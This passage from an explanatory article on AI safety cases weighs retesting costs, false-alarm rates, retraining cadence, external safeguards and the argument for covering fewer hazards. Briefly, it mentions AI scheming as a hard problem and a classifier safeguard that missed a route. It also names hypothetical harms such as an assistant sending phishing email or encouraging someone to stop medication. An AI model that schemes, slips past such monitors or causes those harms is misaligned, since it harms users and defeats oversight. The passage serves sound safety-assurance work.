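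Repeating a broad set of tests on every new version would catch more. Computers can run the tests, but people have to interpret the results. Suppose a harmful behaviour rises from 1 per cent of answers to 2 per cent. If the lab accepts a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, it needs about 1,800 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. With 400 such behaviours to test, it should expect about 20 false alarms per version even if nothing has changed. Investigating them would take 20 hours at an hour each. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false alarms but require more trials for the same chance of detection.

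A gradual release can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test. But it exposes some users to the new weights, and the lab needs a better measure than whether those users like the answers. Keeping the old weights also has risks, such as when attackers already know how to exploit them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends weighing the risk of updating a system against the risk of leaving it alone.

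The lab could also let the analysis set the pace and retrain less often. Suppose a full reassessment takes 60 hours: 25 to review the rows, 20 to investigate false alarms and 15 to look for new hazards. The two analysts, who have ten spare hours a week, could then manage the following:

| New weights | Analyses of other changes the team can finish per week | Average time to analyse one of the eight |
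|---|---|---|
| Every 12 weeks | 9 | 1 week |
| Every 6 weeks | 8 | Grows without limit |
| Every week, with two more analysts | 10 | Half a week |

Slowing retraining or enlarging the team would solve the problem in theory. Two more analysts would probably cost a large lab less than a delay of several weeks, if it could find people with the right skills. More staff would not help if the tests took longer than a week, and Anthropic allowed about a month for its comprehensive assessments.

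Where possible, the lab should also put safeguards outside the model. The program that approves email recipients works the same way after the model is retrained, so the part of the analysis that covers it stays valid. Such safeguards suit harm that requires a command such as "send", but they don't help when the conversation itself is harmful, as when the assistant encourages someone to stop taking a medicine. For hazards like this, the lab still depends on testing the model's behaviour, and has the strongest reason to retrain less often.

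### The argument for covering less

Many people at AI companies would object that nobody has time for all this. They might say that a lab that holds back each new set of weights may lose customers to one that does not, and that if safety staff are scarce, they should work on threats that could kill thousands of people, not on misdirected emails. Mylius cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to produce safety cases that give high assurance, because security and scheming are such hard problems. Even researchers who work on AI safety cases disagree about how much good the cases will do, according to *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?*, a forum post that collected their views.

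Another reason for doubt is that rapid technical change has left little stable consensus about the risks, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes. A 400-row table can look thorough even if the people who wrote it misunderstand how the model works.

Mylius partly agrees with the objection. If a company already knows which hazards matter most, it should concentrate on preventing them rather than aim for full coverage. With STPA, it would still draw a detailed control structure and go through every command, but would write loss scenarios only for the unsafe control actions that could lead to the losses it has chosen to focus on.

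In the email example, this would save some of the four hours spent on loss scenarios. The company would still have to analyze the feature, because an assistant that can send email could also send phishing messages to thousands of people or pass stolen data to someone outside the company. Someone has to look at the feature to notice these risks, and classifying all 40 changes takes only four hours a week.

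Analyzing a feature like this one delays its release by a few days, so competition is a weak reason to skip the analysis. Competition is a much stronger reason not to switch from retraining every week to retraining every 12 weeks. A single lab might be unwilling to make that change unless its competitors did the same.

A lab that concentrates on the worst threats still needs a current description of its system. Anthropic built its biological classifiers to counter one of these threats, but its analysis left out a route on which the classifiers were not running.
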